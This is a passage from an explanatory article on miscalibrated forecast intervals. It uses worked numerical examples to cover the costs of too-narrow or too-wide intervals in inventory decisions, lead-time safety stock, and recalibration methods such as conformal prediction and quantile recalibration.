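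A planner who deliberately widens every interval can lose as much money as one who trusts intervals that are too narrow. Wide intervals look safer in this example partly because it compares errors of equal size in units. The narrow forecast understates the standard deviation by a factor of 20/12. A forecast that overstated it by the same factor would put it at 33.3, and the expected cost would be 55.2, slightly more than with the narrow forecast.

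An interval in the wrong place is just as costly. If the forecast had the correct standard deviation but a mean of 86.8, the shop would again order 119.7 and pay 53.9.

A manager with a target of 98% for the fill rate, the share of total demand that the shop serves, wouldn't notice the problem with the narrow forecast. The order of 119.7 falls short in 16% of periods, but usually by little. The expected shortage is only 1.7 units, so the shop still serves 98.3% of total demand.

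### When a gap is expensive

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a formula that links regret to coverage. The regret equals (cu + co) times the area between the curve F and the target ratio, measured from the actual order to the best one. In the example, the probability of meeting all demand is 11.2 points below the target at an order of 119.7, and the difference narrows to zero at 132.9. The area is 0.63, and multiplying it by cu + co = 20 gives the regret of 12.6.

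Regret therefore grows faster than the error that causes it, because a worse forecast both moves the order further from the best one and increases the difference in probability. If the forecast's standard deviation were 16 instead of 12, the error would be half as large. The shop would meet all demand 90.6% of the time, and its regret would be 2.7, about a fifth of the previous figure. Correcting a gap of a few points therefore reduces regret much less than correcting a large one.

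The target level matters just as much. The table below keeps the narrow forecast, with its standard deviation of 12, and changes only the cost of a shortage:

| Target | Shortage cost per unit (surplus = 1) | Actual chance of meeting all demand | Lowest possible expected cost | Expected cost with the narrow forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50.0% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0% |
| 75% | 3 | 65.7% | 25.4 | 26.4 | 4% |
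| 95% | 19 | 83.8% | 41.3 | 53.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 | 91.9% | 53.3 | 101.9 | 91% |

The forecast's 90% interval covers 67.6% of outcomes in every row. When shortages and surpluses cost the same, the shop orders the median, so the width of the interval makes no difference. At the 99% target, the same forecast nearly doubles the expected cost.

All of this assumes that the confidence level reflects the shop's real costs, and recalibration guarantees a saving only if it does. Many organizations choose 95% out of habit. If a shortage really cost five times as much as a surplus, the best order would be the 83% quantile, or 119.3. The narrow forecast at the 95% level gives almost the same order, 119.7. Correcting the forecast but keeping the 95% level would raise the expected cost from 30.0 to 35.4.

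### Yes-or-no decisions

Other fixed-level rules produce a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a grid operator switches off a backup generator whenever the lower end of a 90% interval for wind power is at least 50 megawatts. If recalibration moves the lower end from 70 to 62, the operator still switches the generator off. If it moves the lower end from 55 to 47, the operator keeps the generator running. Recalibration changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the old lower end and the new one.

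The number of changed decisions therefore depends on how often forecasts fall near the threshold. Suppose recalibration lowers every bound by 8 megawatts, so that decisions change when the old bound was between 50 and 58. If a wind farm's old bounds were spread evenly from 0 to 200 megawatts, the operator would change 4% of decisions. Another wind farm with the same coverage gap could have old bounds spread evenly from 40 to 60 megawatts, and its operator would change 40%.

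Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, studied rules that compare a predicted probability with a threshold. The generator rule is one of these, because the lower end of an equal-tailed 90% interval reaches 50 megawatts only when the forecast gives at least a 95% chance of that much wind power. They proved that miscalibration causes no loss where the original and recalibrated probabilities lead to the same decision. Where the decisions differ, the loss is the distance between the true frequency and the best threshold, multiplied by the combined loss from the two possible mistakes.

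For example, suppose a needless machine inspection costs $20 and a missed fault costs $80. Inspection pays when the probability of a fault is at least 20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20%. If a model gives a group of machines a 30% probability of a fault, the engineer inspects them. If 25% actually have faults, inspection is still the right choice and the model's error does no harm. If only 15% have faults, needless inspections cost an average of $17 per machine (85% of $20), while skipping the inspections would cost $12 (15% of $80). The error then costs $5 per machine, which is $100 × (0.20 − 0.15).

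Ordering stock is a series of these decisions, one for each unit. With costs of 19 and 1, a unit is worth buying if its chance of selling is at least 5%. Because its forecast was too narrow, the shop left out about 13 units whose true chances of selling were between 5% and 16%, and the losses on those units add up to the regret of 12.6. Stock orders are more sensitive to a gap than single yes-or-no decisions because some unit is almost always close to the 5% threshold. Even a small error in the quantile therefore changes the order, though a small change costs little. A gap usually leaves a single yes-or-no decision unchanged, but when it does change the decision, the whole action is wrong.

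### Can the user simply ask for a higher level?

A shop that knows its forecasts are too narrow could keep them and use a higher quantile. In the example, the best order is 32.9 units above the mean, which is 2.74 of the forecast's standard deviations, so the shop would use the 99.7% quantile.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that moving the threshold removes all the regret that miscalibration causes, just as recalibration does, if the observed frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. Recalibration works even without this condition. Moving the threshold also saves no effort, because the user has to compare past forecasts with outcomes to find the right threshold, which is the same work as recalibrating.

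The quantile to request also depends on the target. With the same narrow forecast, a shop that wanted to meet all demand 75% of the time would have to request the 87% quantile. For a 99% target, it would need the 99.995% quantile, which demand should exceed only about once in 19,000 periods. No shop has enough records to check that level directly, so it would have to trust the assumed bell curve far into the tail.

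Some models don't offer high confidence levels. The forecasting model in *t₀* (2026) produces five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and was not trained on any beyond them. A shop with a 95% target would have to extrapolate, which Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Forecasts* is unreliable for extreme quantiles such as 99%. Requesting a higher confidence level also doesn't help if actual coverage doesn't rise with the stated level, as with the small language models on FermiEval.

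A single higher level can't suit every product either. Suppose the shop requests the 99.7% quantile for two products, one with the narrow forecast and one with a correct forecast. It saves 12.6 on the first but loses 13.9 on the second, because it orders 154.8 units instead of 132.9. The shop would have done better to leave both orders unchanged.

Users without a record of past errors have even less information. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) addresses how far to move a treatment threshold when doctors know only a limit on how wrong the predicted risks may be. This situation calls for a worst-case rule.

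### Orders that have to cover several weeks

The newsvendor places one order for one period. Most shops wait for deliveries, so their stock has to cover demand over the lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving it. Safety stock is the stock a shop holds on top of forecast demand. The standard textbook method calculates it by multiplying the standard deviation of one-week forecast errors by the square root of the lead time in weeks, and then by 1.645 for a 95% target.

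Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, proved that this safety stock is too small even in the simplest case, where weekly demand varies independently around a constant mean. The method treats forecast errors in different weeks as independent, but they are correlated because every week's forecast uses the same estimate of the mean. If that estimate is 5 units too low, the total forecast for a four-week lead time is 20 units too low.

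Let Y₁ to Y_L be the demands in the L weeks of the lead time, μ their true mean, σ² their variance and Ŷ the weekly forecast. The total forecast error is

(Y₁ + … + Y_L) − LŶ = [(Y₁ − μ) + … + (Y_L − μ)] + L(μ − Ŷ)

The square brackets contain the weekly fluctuations, which are independent, so their variances add up to Lσ². The term L(μ − Ŷ) is a single estimation error multiplied by L, so its variance is L²Var(Ŷ). It depends only on past demand and the fluctuations only on future demand, so the two are independent as well. The variance of the total error is therefore

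Lσ² + L²Var(Ŷ)

The textbook method multiplies the one-week error variance, σ² + Var(Ŷ), by L and gets Lσ² + LVar(Ŷ). Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *On the calculation of safety stocks*, had already isolated the missing part, L(L − 1)Var(Ŷ), which comes from the correlation between the weekly errors. For normally distributed demand, safety stock is proportional to the standard deviation of the total error. The shop should therefore multiply it by

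√[(Lσ² + L²Var(Ŷ)) ÷ (Lσ² + LVar(Ŷ))]

If the forecast is the average of the last M weeks, Var(Ŷ) is σ²/M, and the correction factor simplifies to √[1 + (L − 1)/(M + 1)]. It grows with the lead time and shrinks as the forecast averages more weeks.

In their main example, Prak and colleagues used a standard deviation of 2 units, a lead time of four periods and a 95% target. With a forecast based on eight past periods, the textbook variance is 16 + 2 = 18, while the correct one is 16 + 8 = 24. The textbook safety stock is 7.0 units, and the shop needs 8.1. Their formulas give these results for different amounts of data:

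| Past periods in the forecast | Extra safety stock needed if σ is known | Chance of meeting all demand, σ known | Chance of meeting all demand, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 90.3% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 15% | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| 12 | 11% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| 52 | 3% | 94.5% | 94.2% |

The last column is more realistic, because a shop that has to estimate its mean demand rarely knows the standard deviation. Student's t distribution again corrects that error. With eight past periods, the shop should use the correct variance and replace 1.645 with 1.895, which together increase the safety stock by 33%.

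Prak and colleagues also tested a cruder method that uses only the variance of demand, Lσ², and ignores the error in the estimated mean. They report that with eight past periods of data, the shop meets all demand 92% of the time under the textbook method and 89% under the cruder one. Their formula gives 91% for the cruder method if σ is known and 89% if the shop must estimate it.

In their abstract, Prak and colleagues warn that safety stocks can be up to 30% too low and service up to 10 points below target. The 10-point figure matches the textbook method's result when the forecast is the last period's demand. The 30% figure matches the cruder method's result with a six-period lead time and exponential smoothing, a forecast that gives recent demand more weight. The paper also reports worse results on both measures, including service as much as 17.5 points below target with the cruder method.

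These extremes come from forecasts that use very little data. With a year of weekly records, the shortfall is less than one point. But shops often have a good reason to use short records, because average demand changes and makes old sales misleading. *A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models* (Prak and Teunter, 2019) later extended the correction to any demand distribution and any method of estimation.

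The shortfall is much larger when average demand drifts. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* (Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan, 2021) simulated six kinds of demand, three with a stable average and three with a drifting one, over periods of three and six weeks. At a 95% target, the textbook method fell 6 to 9 points short when the average was stable and 18 to 24 points short when it drifted. In the worst case, the shop ran out almost six times as often as intended. Much of the shortfall remained even when the forecaster knew the equation that generated demand, because a random change in one week carries over into the following weeks and makes their errors correlated.

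As a simple alternative, Saoud and colleagues recommend recording the total forecast error over each past lead time and using the standard deviation of those totals. This came within about one point of the 95% target for stable demand and within 6 to 8 points for drifting demand. The improvement required more stock, though, and no method gave both fewer lost sales and less surplus than the others.

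The textbook method doesn't always leave too little stock. When Saoud and colleagues tested it and two alternatives on an American retailer's daily dairy sales, the results ranged from about 8 percentage points below target to 7 above. The methods tended to overshoot at the 85% target and with longer lead times. The researchers suggest that sales promotions had inflated the measured errors.

In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) found that a consumer-goods company was holding more stock than it needed. The company used the square-root formula and then scaled the result with forecast sales. The study covered 153 of the company's products, which made up 96% of production volume. Weekly errors were strongly positively correlated in half of them, which on its own would make the formula's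 safety stock too small. Yet in a simulation of 2025, a method fitted to each product's own errors reduced average stock by 9.9% without a statistically significant fall in the fill rate.

Overly optimistic forecasts may explain part of the excess, because a planner who treats a consistent overestimate as random uncertainty adds safety stock to a forecast that is already too high. The new method also allowed for other distribution shapes and targeted a fill rate instead of a chance of running out, so it's unclear how much each change saved. Still, the result suggests that correcting a forecast's uncertainty doesn't always mean buying more stock.

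The lead-time problem also affects modern forecasting models, even those with perfectly calibrated weekly intervals. Suppose weekly demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop needs enough stock for four weeks. If the weeks are independent, the 95% quantile of total demand is 466 units. If they rise and fall together, it is 532. A shop that orders 466 in that case meets all demand only 79% of the time, while one that orders 532 when the weeks are independent buys 66 units more than it needs for 95% coverage. The weekly intervals are identical in both cases, so the shop can't use them to choose between the two orders.

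Perez-Diaz and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. To resolve it, the shop needs a model that simulates whole sequences of future weeks, so that it can add up each sequence and take the 95% quantile of the totals. Two-thirds of the recent models the researchers surveyed produce only a single forecast or a separate distribution for each period.

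## How are intervals corrected after a model has been trained?

Forecasters can often close a coverage gap without retraining the model. They set aside past cases that the model never saw in training, compare its forecasts with the outcomes, and use the errors to adjust every later interval. This adjustment is called recalibration, and the cases set aside are called the calibration set.

The main methods are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a baker's model forecasts each day's sales as a bell curve. Its 90% interval extends 10 loaves on either side of the forecast on ordinary days and 30 on market days, whose dates the baker now knows in advance. On the 19 days in the calibration set, sales differed from the forecast by these amounts:

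| Kind of day | Model's 90% interval | Sales minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (12 days) | Forecast ± 10 | −14, −11, −8, −6, −4, −2, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 |
| Market (7 days) | Forecast ± 30 | −39, −21, −12, 6, 18, 33, 48 |

The intervals contain 13 of the 19 outcomes, so their coverage is only 68%.

### One factor for every width

The simplest correction widens every interval in the same proportion. The baker takes four steps:

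1. Divide the size of each error by half the width of that day's interval. The error of −14 on an ordinary day gives 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4, and the error of 48 on a market day gives 48 ÷ 30 = 1.6.
2. Sort the 19 ratios from smallest to largest.
3. Find the smallest ratio that at least 90% of the ratios do not exceed. Because 90% of 19 is 17.1, this is the 18th, which is 1.4.
4. Multiply the width of every later interval by 1.4.

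The new intervals extend 14 loaves either side of the forecast on ordinary days and 42 on market days. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the same correction for models that predict a standard deviation for each case. The forecaster divides each error by the predicted standard deviation and uses the chosen ratio in place of the bell curve's multiplier of 1.645.

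Epstein and colleagues describe a related method for language models. It uses a single number, the temperature, to flatten the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If those probabilities form a bell curve, a temperature of T multiplies the curve's standard deviation by √T.

A single factor is easy to estimate because every held-out error contributes to it. Step 3 as written gives only approximately correct coverage, though the approximation improves with more data. The ranking rule of conformal prediction, explained below, replaces this approximation with a guarantee.

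The factor doesn't move the centers of the intervals, and market-day intervals stay three times as wide as ordinary ones. It also applies only to the coverage level the baker fitted it for. In the earlier example of a baker who couldn't foresee market days, the 90% interval was too wide and would need a factor of 0.69, while the 99% interval was too narrow and would need a factor of 1.73.

### Relabeling the model's quantiles

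Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects all levels at once. It uses the reliability curve described earlier to look up which of the model's quantiles to use. The steps are:

1. For each held-out case, find the stated level at which the outcome fell. An outcome equal to the model's 80% quantile gets the value 80%.
2. For each stated level, count the share of outcomes at or below it.
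3. Fit a curve through these points that never falls as the stated level rises. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the closest such curve without assuming any particular shape.
4. For a 90% interval, find the stated levels at which the curve reaches 5% and 95%, and use the model's quantiles at those levels as the two ends.

Suppose 1,000 held-out cases give this curve:

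| Level stated by the model | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes at or below that quantile | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 95% |

The model's 90% interval, between its 5% and 95% quantiles, contains only 76% of outcomes. Its 98% interval, between the 1% and 99% quantiles, contains 90%, so it becomes the new 90% interval. For a bell-curve forecast with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the interval widens by 41%, from 83.6–116.4 to 76.7–123.3. A shop that orders stock up to the 95% quantile would raise its order from 116.4 to 123.3.

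In the baker's data, the lowest outcome relative to its forecast was at the model's 1.1% quantile and the highest was at the 99.6% quantile. Because there are only 19 days of data, these two outcomes set the ends of the new interval, which runs from 14 loaves below the forecast to 16 above on ordinary days, and from 42 below to 48 above on market days. Unlike a single factor, this method can move the two ends by different amounts, so it can also correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

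Kuleshov and colleagues promise calibration only if there is enough independent data from the same source as the new cases. The tails need the most data, because only about ten of 1,000 calibrated forecasts would have outcomes below the 1% quantile, leaving very few cases to fit the curve there. The method also needs a model that gives a whole distribution, or at least quantiles far enough out. It couldn't have produced a 90% interval from the FermiEval language models' stated intervals, because even their 99% intervals contained only about 65% of the answers.

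In tests on eight data sets with 194 to 8,192 examples, recalibration reduced a Bayesian neural network's average calibration error, measured by the same sum of squared distances as before, from 0.125 to 0.030. The error fell on all eight data sets. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. The researchers fitted the curve on the model's own training data, against their own advice, and saw no significant overfitting. Doing this is risky with models that fit their training data almost perfectly.

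### Split conformal prediction

A model that produces only a single number for each case has no widths or quantiles to correct. Split conformal prediction builds an interval from its held-out errors. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of intervals by ranking errors, and "split" refers to dividing the data between training and calibration. For a 90% interval, the allowed share of misses, α, is 0.1. The steps are:

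1. Compute the size of the error on each of n held-out cases.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Add this error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

With 19 days, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The two largest errors in the baker's data are 48 and 39, so the 18th smallest is 39. Every interval now extends 39 loaves on either side of the forecast.

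The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of any sequence of errors. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

If there are no ties, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when it is sorted with the 19 old errors from smallest to largest. It is no larger than the 18th-smallest old error exactly when at most 17 old errors are smaller than it, meaning its rank is 18 or lower. The probability of that is 18/20 = 90%.

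The same argument works for any n and α. The new error has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because the formula for k rounds up. Rounding adds less than one rank, so coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a general version of the rank argument, which shows that ties can only raise coverage further. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how good the model is.

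The "+ 1" in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 errors, a baker who took the smallest error that covered 90% of the calibration days would use the 18th, and the resulting interval would have an expected coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The conformal rule uses the 19th, which raises expected coverage to 90.5%.

With nine errors, the rank is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the largest error gives exactly 90% coverage. With eight, the rank is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error. Tomorrow's error has an 8/9 (88.9%) chance of being no larger than the largest of the eight, so an interval built from these ranks must be infinitely wide to guarantee 90% coverage. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an equivalent rule, in which the forecaster adds an infinitely large error to the list and takes the ordinary 90% quantile. With fewer than nine real errors, that quantile is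 infinite.

Higher coverage levels need more data. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors to be finite, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. With exactly 99 errors, the width of the 99% interval depends only on the largest one.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The weakness of split conformal prediction in the baker's case is obvious. The interval extends 39 loaves on either side on ordinary days, when no error exceeded 14. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, kept the rank argument but started from intervals whose widths already vary from case to case. The steps are:

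1. Train a model to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles for each case.
2. Give each held-out case a score. If the outcome is outside the interval, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If it is inside, the score is minus its distance from the nearer end.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative.

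Quantile regression, used in step 1, trains the model with a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls below the prediction. This is the same 19-to-1 ratio that led the shop to stock the 95% quantile of demand.

The baker already has suitable intervals and can go straight to step 2. The outcome of 48 on a market day is 18 loaves beyond its interval, and the outcome of −39 is 9 beyond. These are the two highest scores, so the 18th lowest is 9. Adding 9 loaves to each side gives new intervals that extend 19 loaves on either side on ordinary days and 39 on market days.

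The proof is the same as before, with scores in place of errors. A new outcome falls inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is no higher than the chosen score, which happens at least 90% of the time if the scores are exchangeable. The one-factor method gets the same guarantee if the forecaster treats the method's ratios as scores and uses the conformal rank. With 19 days that rank is again the 18th, so the baker's factor of 1.4 already has this guarantee. Epstein and colleagues used Romano and colleagues' score to correct the FermiEval intervals discussed earlier.

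The guarantee limits the combined misses on both sides, so for a shop that stocks to the upper end, all of the permitted 10% could be shortages. Romano and colleagues also give a version that ranks the scores for each end separately and allows a miss rate of 5% on each side. With 19 days, it uses the largest score on each side, 9 below and 18 above, so the market-day interval runs from 39 loaves below the forecast to 48 above. In their experiments with neural networks, this stronger guarantee made intervals about 13% wider on average.

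### The same 19 days under each method

All four corrections have an expected coverage of exactly 90% with 19 exchangeable days and no ties. This includes quantile recalibration, because tomorrow's outcome has an 18 in 20 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the 19 earlier levels. The methods differ in how wide the intervals become:

| Method | Ordinary days | Market days | Average width | Average width if the model had swapped its intervals |
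|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | ± 10 | ± 30 | 34.7 | 45.3 |
| One factor | ± 14 | ± 42 | 48.6 | 176.5 |
| Quantile recalibration | −14 to +16 | −42 to +48 | 52.1 | 196.9 |
| Split conformal | ± 39 | ± 39 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | ± 19 | ± 39 | 52.7 | 103.3 |

The single factor gives the narrowest intervals here because the misses were roughly proportional to the widths. If the model's intervals had been too narrow by the same number of loaves every day, adding a constant would have worked better.

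The last column shows what happens if the model ranks easy and hard days wrongly, giving intervals of ± 30 on ordinary days and ± 10 on market days, while its errors stay the same. Coverage before correction would still be 68%, and every method would still bring the expected coverage to 90%. But the single factor would be 3.9, which would widen the baker's interval on ordinary days from ± 30 to ± 117. Split conformal prediction would be the best choice, because it ignores the model's widths.

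Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the intervals depends mostly on the score. If the scores rank cases well, easy cases get narrow intervals and hard cases get wide ones. A forecaster can check this before choosing a method by comparing the widths of the model's intervals with the size of its errors on held-out data.

### Tests on larger data sets

Romano and colleagues compared the methods on 11 data sets, including medical spending, bike rentals and the strength of concrete. They divided each data set at random 20 times and aimed for 90% coverage. Widths are in multiples of the average size of the outcome. The results for neural networks were:

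| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted quantiles without correction | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Split conformal | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Split conformal, scaled by predicted error size | 89.95% | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.05% | 1.40 |

Conformalized quantile regression gave intervals 35% shorter than split conformal prediction at almost the same coverage. Its intervals were even shorter than the uncorrected ones, partly because the researchers had also tuned which quantiles the model should predict. The scaled version, which applies one factor to predicted error sizes, did less well. Romano and colleagues explain that it learns those sizes from errors on the training data, which are too small and are a poor guide to where the model will go wrong on new cases.

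More recent comparisons also show that conformal methods correct average coverage, but that coverage still varies with the input. Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, tested several methods on artificial data that followed a wave, with noise whose standard deviation grew from 0.1 at one end to 0.7 at the other. Split conformal intervals had nearly the same width throughout, so they were too wide at the low-noise end and too narrow at the noisy end. Even if the model predicted the wave exactly and the cases were evenly spread, a fixed-width 90% interval would cover only about 70% of outcomes at the noisy end and be more than four times as wide as necessary at the low-noise end.

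Conformalized quantile regression followed the noise much more closely. Araz and Spannowsky also tested a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. Its intervals were too narrow at the noisy end, and multiplying all their widths by a single factor restored overall coverage while keeping the variation in width.

*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) compared conformal methods with neural networks that predict both a mean and a variance. The conformal intervals reached the expected coverage, but most of the networks' intervals did not. One network variant covered 89.4% of outcomes at a stated 90%, but only 96.9% at a stated 99%, where it missed about three times as often as stated. Someone who acts on a 99% interval should therefore recalibrate at 99%.

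Even the more flexible methods can produce intervals too wide to be useful when their inputs are weak. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods on AI models that grade other models' work from 1 to 5. Every method received the same five numbers describing the probabilities the grader gave to each score. Conformalized quantile regression produced intervals that ran from about 1 to 5, the whole scale. Two of the better methods still produced intervals averaging about 3 points wide on a scale that spans 4, and one of them covered just 86.3% of the true scores.

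In time-series forecasting, replacing a model's own intervals with intervals of one fixed width can worsen the interval score. Heurich and colleagues used split conformal prediction to put fixed-width intervals around the single-number forecasts of TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, on the same 22 data sets as before and again with a target of 80%. Coverage was 77% for all three, and the interval scores were 23% to 31% worse than those of the models' own intervals. For TabPFN-TS, both kinds of interval had the same average width, 0.48 standard deviations of the data, and their coverage differed by one point. The fixed-width intervals scored worse because their misses were larger, contributing 0.65 to the score instead of 0.38. Heurich and colleagues' own method, which builds each interval from errors made in similar past situations, reduced but did not remove the difference for TiRex. A forecaster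 whose model already has informative widths would do better to scale or shift its intervals than to discard them. The coverage of 77% also shows that the guarantee weakens for time series, where the order of the cases carries information.

### How much depends on the calibration set?

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have drawn, but a forecaster has only one. If the market day with an error of −39 had been a quiet day, the baker's split conformal interval would have been ± 33 rather than ± 39 and would have covered fewer future days.

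The ranks of the errors determine how much coverage varies. For each of the n errors, there is a true probability that a new error will be no larger. If the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever that distribution is. The interval's cutoff is the k-th smallest error, so its true coverage is the k-th smallest of these probabilities. This coverage follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for random proportions, with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is m = k/(n + 1) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2).

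With 100 errors, the rank is 91 and the mean is 91/101 = 90.1%. The standard deviation is √(0.901 × 0.099/102), or about 3 percentage points. Other sizes give these results for a 90% interval:

| Errors in the calibration set | Rank used | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18th | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
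| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Less than 0.01% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on about 1,000 errors for most purposes, which usually puts coverage between 88% and 92%. Any later check adds its own sampling error. If a forecaster calibrates on 100 cases and then counts hits on another 100, the hit rate has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points around 90%, even if nothing has gone wrong.

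Average coverage over hypothetical calibration sets may not reassure someone who needs a fixed confidence level. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues simulated the correction 10,000 times, using 100 errors each time. Around 46% of the corrected intervals covered less than 90% of new cases, and around 10% covered less than 86%. They propose using a higher rank so that coverage reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen level of confidence.

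To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage with 100 errors, the forecaster would use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. Average coverage would rise to 95%, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals would be about 19% wider. This stricter guarantee needs at least 29 errors, because even the largest of 28 fails to reach 90% coverage slightly more than 5% of the time. Whether the extra width is worthwhile depends on how the forecasts are used. A shop that makes thousands of small orders with many separately calibrated models can accept that some will fall short, but an aircraft designer who relies on one model may not be able to accept that risk.

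Outside knowledge can also make coverage steadier. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) tested this in eight simulated settings with 100 calibration cases. Information about the average of the input variables reduced the variance of coverage by 13% on average. Information about the average score reduced it by 58%, which would bring a standard deviation of 3 points down to about 1.9. Information about the average score is harder to get, though, because scores depend on outcomes.

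Coverage is sure to follow the beta distribution only when the cases are independent and come from one source. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that coverage may not follow this distribution if the cases depend on each other or the source changes.

The forecaster can't train the model on cases set aside for calibration. Romano and colleagues split their training data equally between fitting the model and calibrating it. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, treat the proportion as something to tune. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) examines two methods that need no separate calibration set. Full conformal prediction refits the model with each candidate value for the new outcome, and the jackknife+ refits it once for every training case, leaving that case out. Both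 make better use of scarce data but can take far more computing, and the jackknife+ has a weaker coverage guarantee.

The shortage is worse if the forecaster wants a separate correction for each kind of case. The baker has only seven errors from market days, which is too few for a finite 90% interval.

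## When does a corrected interval still fail the person acting on it?

Recalibration usually brings average coverage close to the nominal level, but most decisions depend on coverage in particular situations. Hospitals need reliable forecasts in winter, traders may act only on the forecasts that look most certain, and a shop has to survive a bad month even if its intervals are right over the year. In each case, intervals with correct average coverage can miss much more often than stated.

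### Seasons and storms

In the winter of 2022/23, deaths in Germany were about 10% above the expected number, and journalists asked demographers whether that was unusual. The answer depends on the width of the prediction interval around the expected deaths. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* (Duerst and Schöley, 2024, *Population Health Metrics*) compares two main ways of calculating that interval for weekly deaths in 23 countries. The standard statistical model assumes that relative errors are equally large all year, but they are larger in winter because nobody knows in advance how severe the flu will be. The alternative builds intervals from past forecast errors and lets their width vary with the season.

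| 95% intervals | Whole year | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, standard model | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage, past errors | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% |
| Interval score, standard model | 0.365 | 0.553 | 0.376 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Interval score, past errors | 0.346 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.310 | 0.241 |

Anyone who looked only at full-year coverage would choose the standard model, although its winter intervals miss the outcome three times as often as stated. The other method has a better (lower) interval score over the full year and in every season except summer.

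The standard intervals had no correction. If the errors in each season follow a bell curve, widening every interval by about 12% would raise average coverage to 95%, but winter coverage would still be only 89%. Autumn coverage, already above 99%, would rise further.

The choice of method also changes the answer to the journalists. With the standard intervals, 8% to 12% more deaths than expected would fall outside the interval in most countries, at any time of year. With the seasonal intervals, the excess may have to reach 16%, or more in small populations. A single winter week with 10% more deaths than expected is therefore not clear evidence of anything unusual in Germany. In France, a normal winter week has up to a 20% chance of an excess that large.

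Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, forecast how much a tropical cyclone's winds would change over 24 hours. Their main 90% intervals covered 91.7% of outcomes in storms held out from calibration. But every method covered less than 90% of the cases of rapid intensification, which meteorologists define as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour). There were 97 such cases among the 1,150 tested. In one forecast for Hurricane Otis, the interval ran from +9 to +40 knots, and the wind rose by 90 knots.

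The cyclone result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the winter result, because the researchers chose the 97 cases by their outcomes. Suppose a forecaster issued the same correctly calibrated interval for every storm. The largest 5% of wind changes, about 58 of the 1,150, would lie above it. All 58 would be among the 97 rapid intensifications, so the interval would cover only about 40% of that group. A fairer test would group storms before the forecast by their risk of rapid intensification, which Azizi and colleagues suggest for future work. The misses still matter a great deal to people on the coast, because they are concentrated in the most dangerous storms.

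### How the interval score reveals the problem

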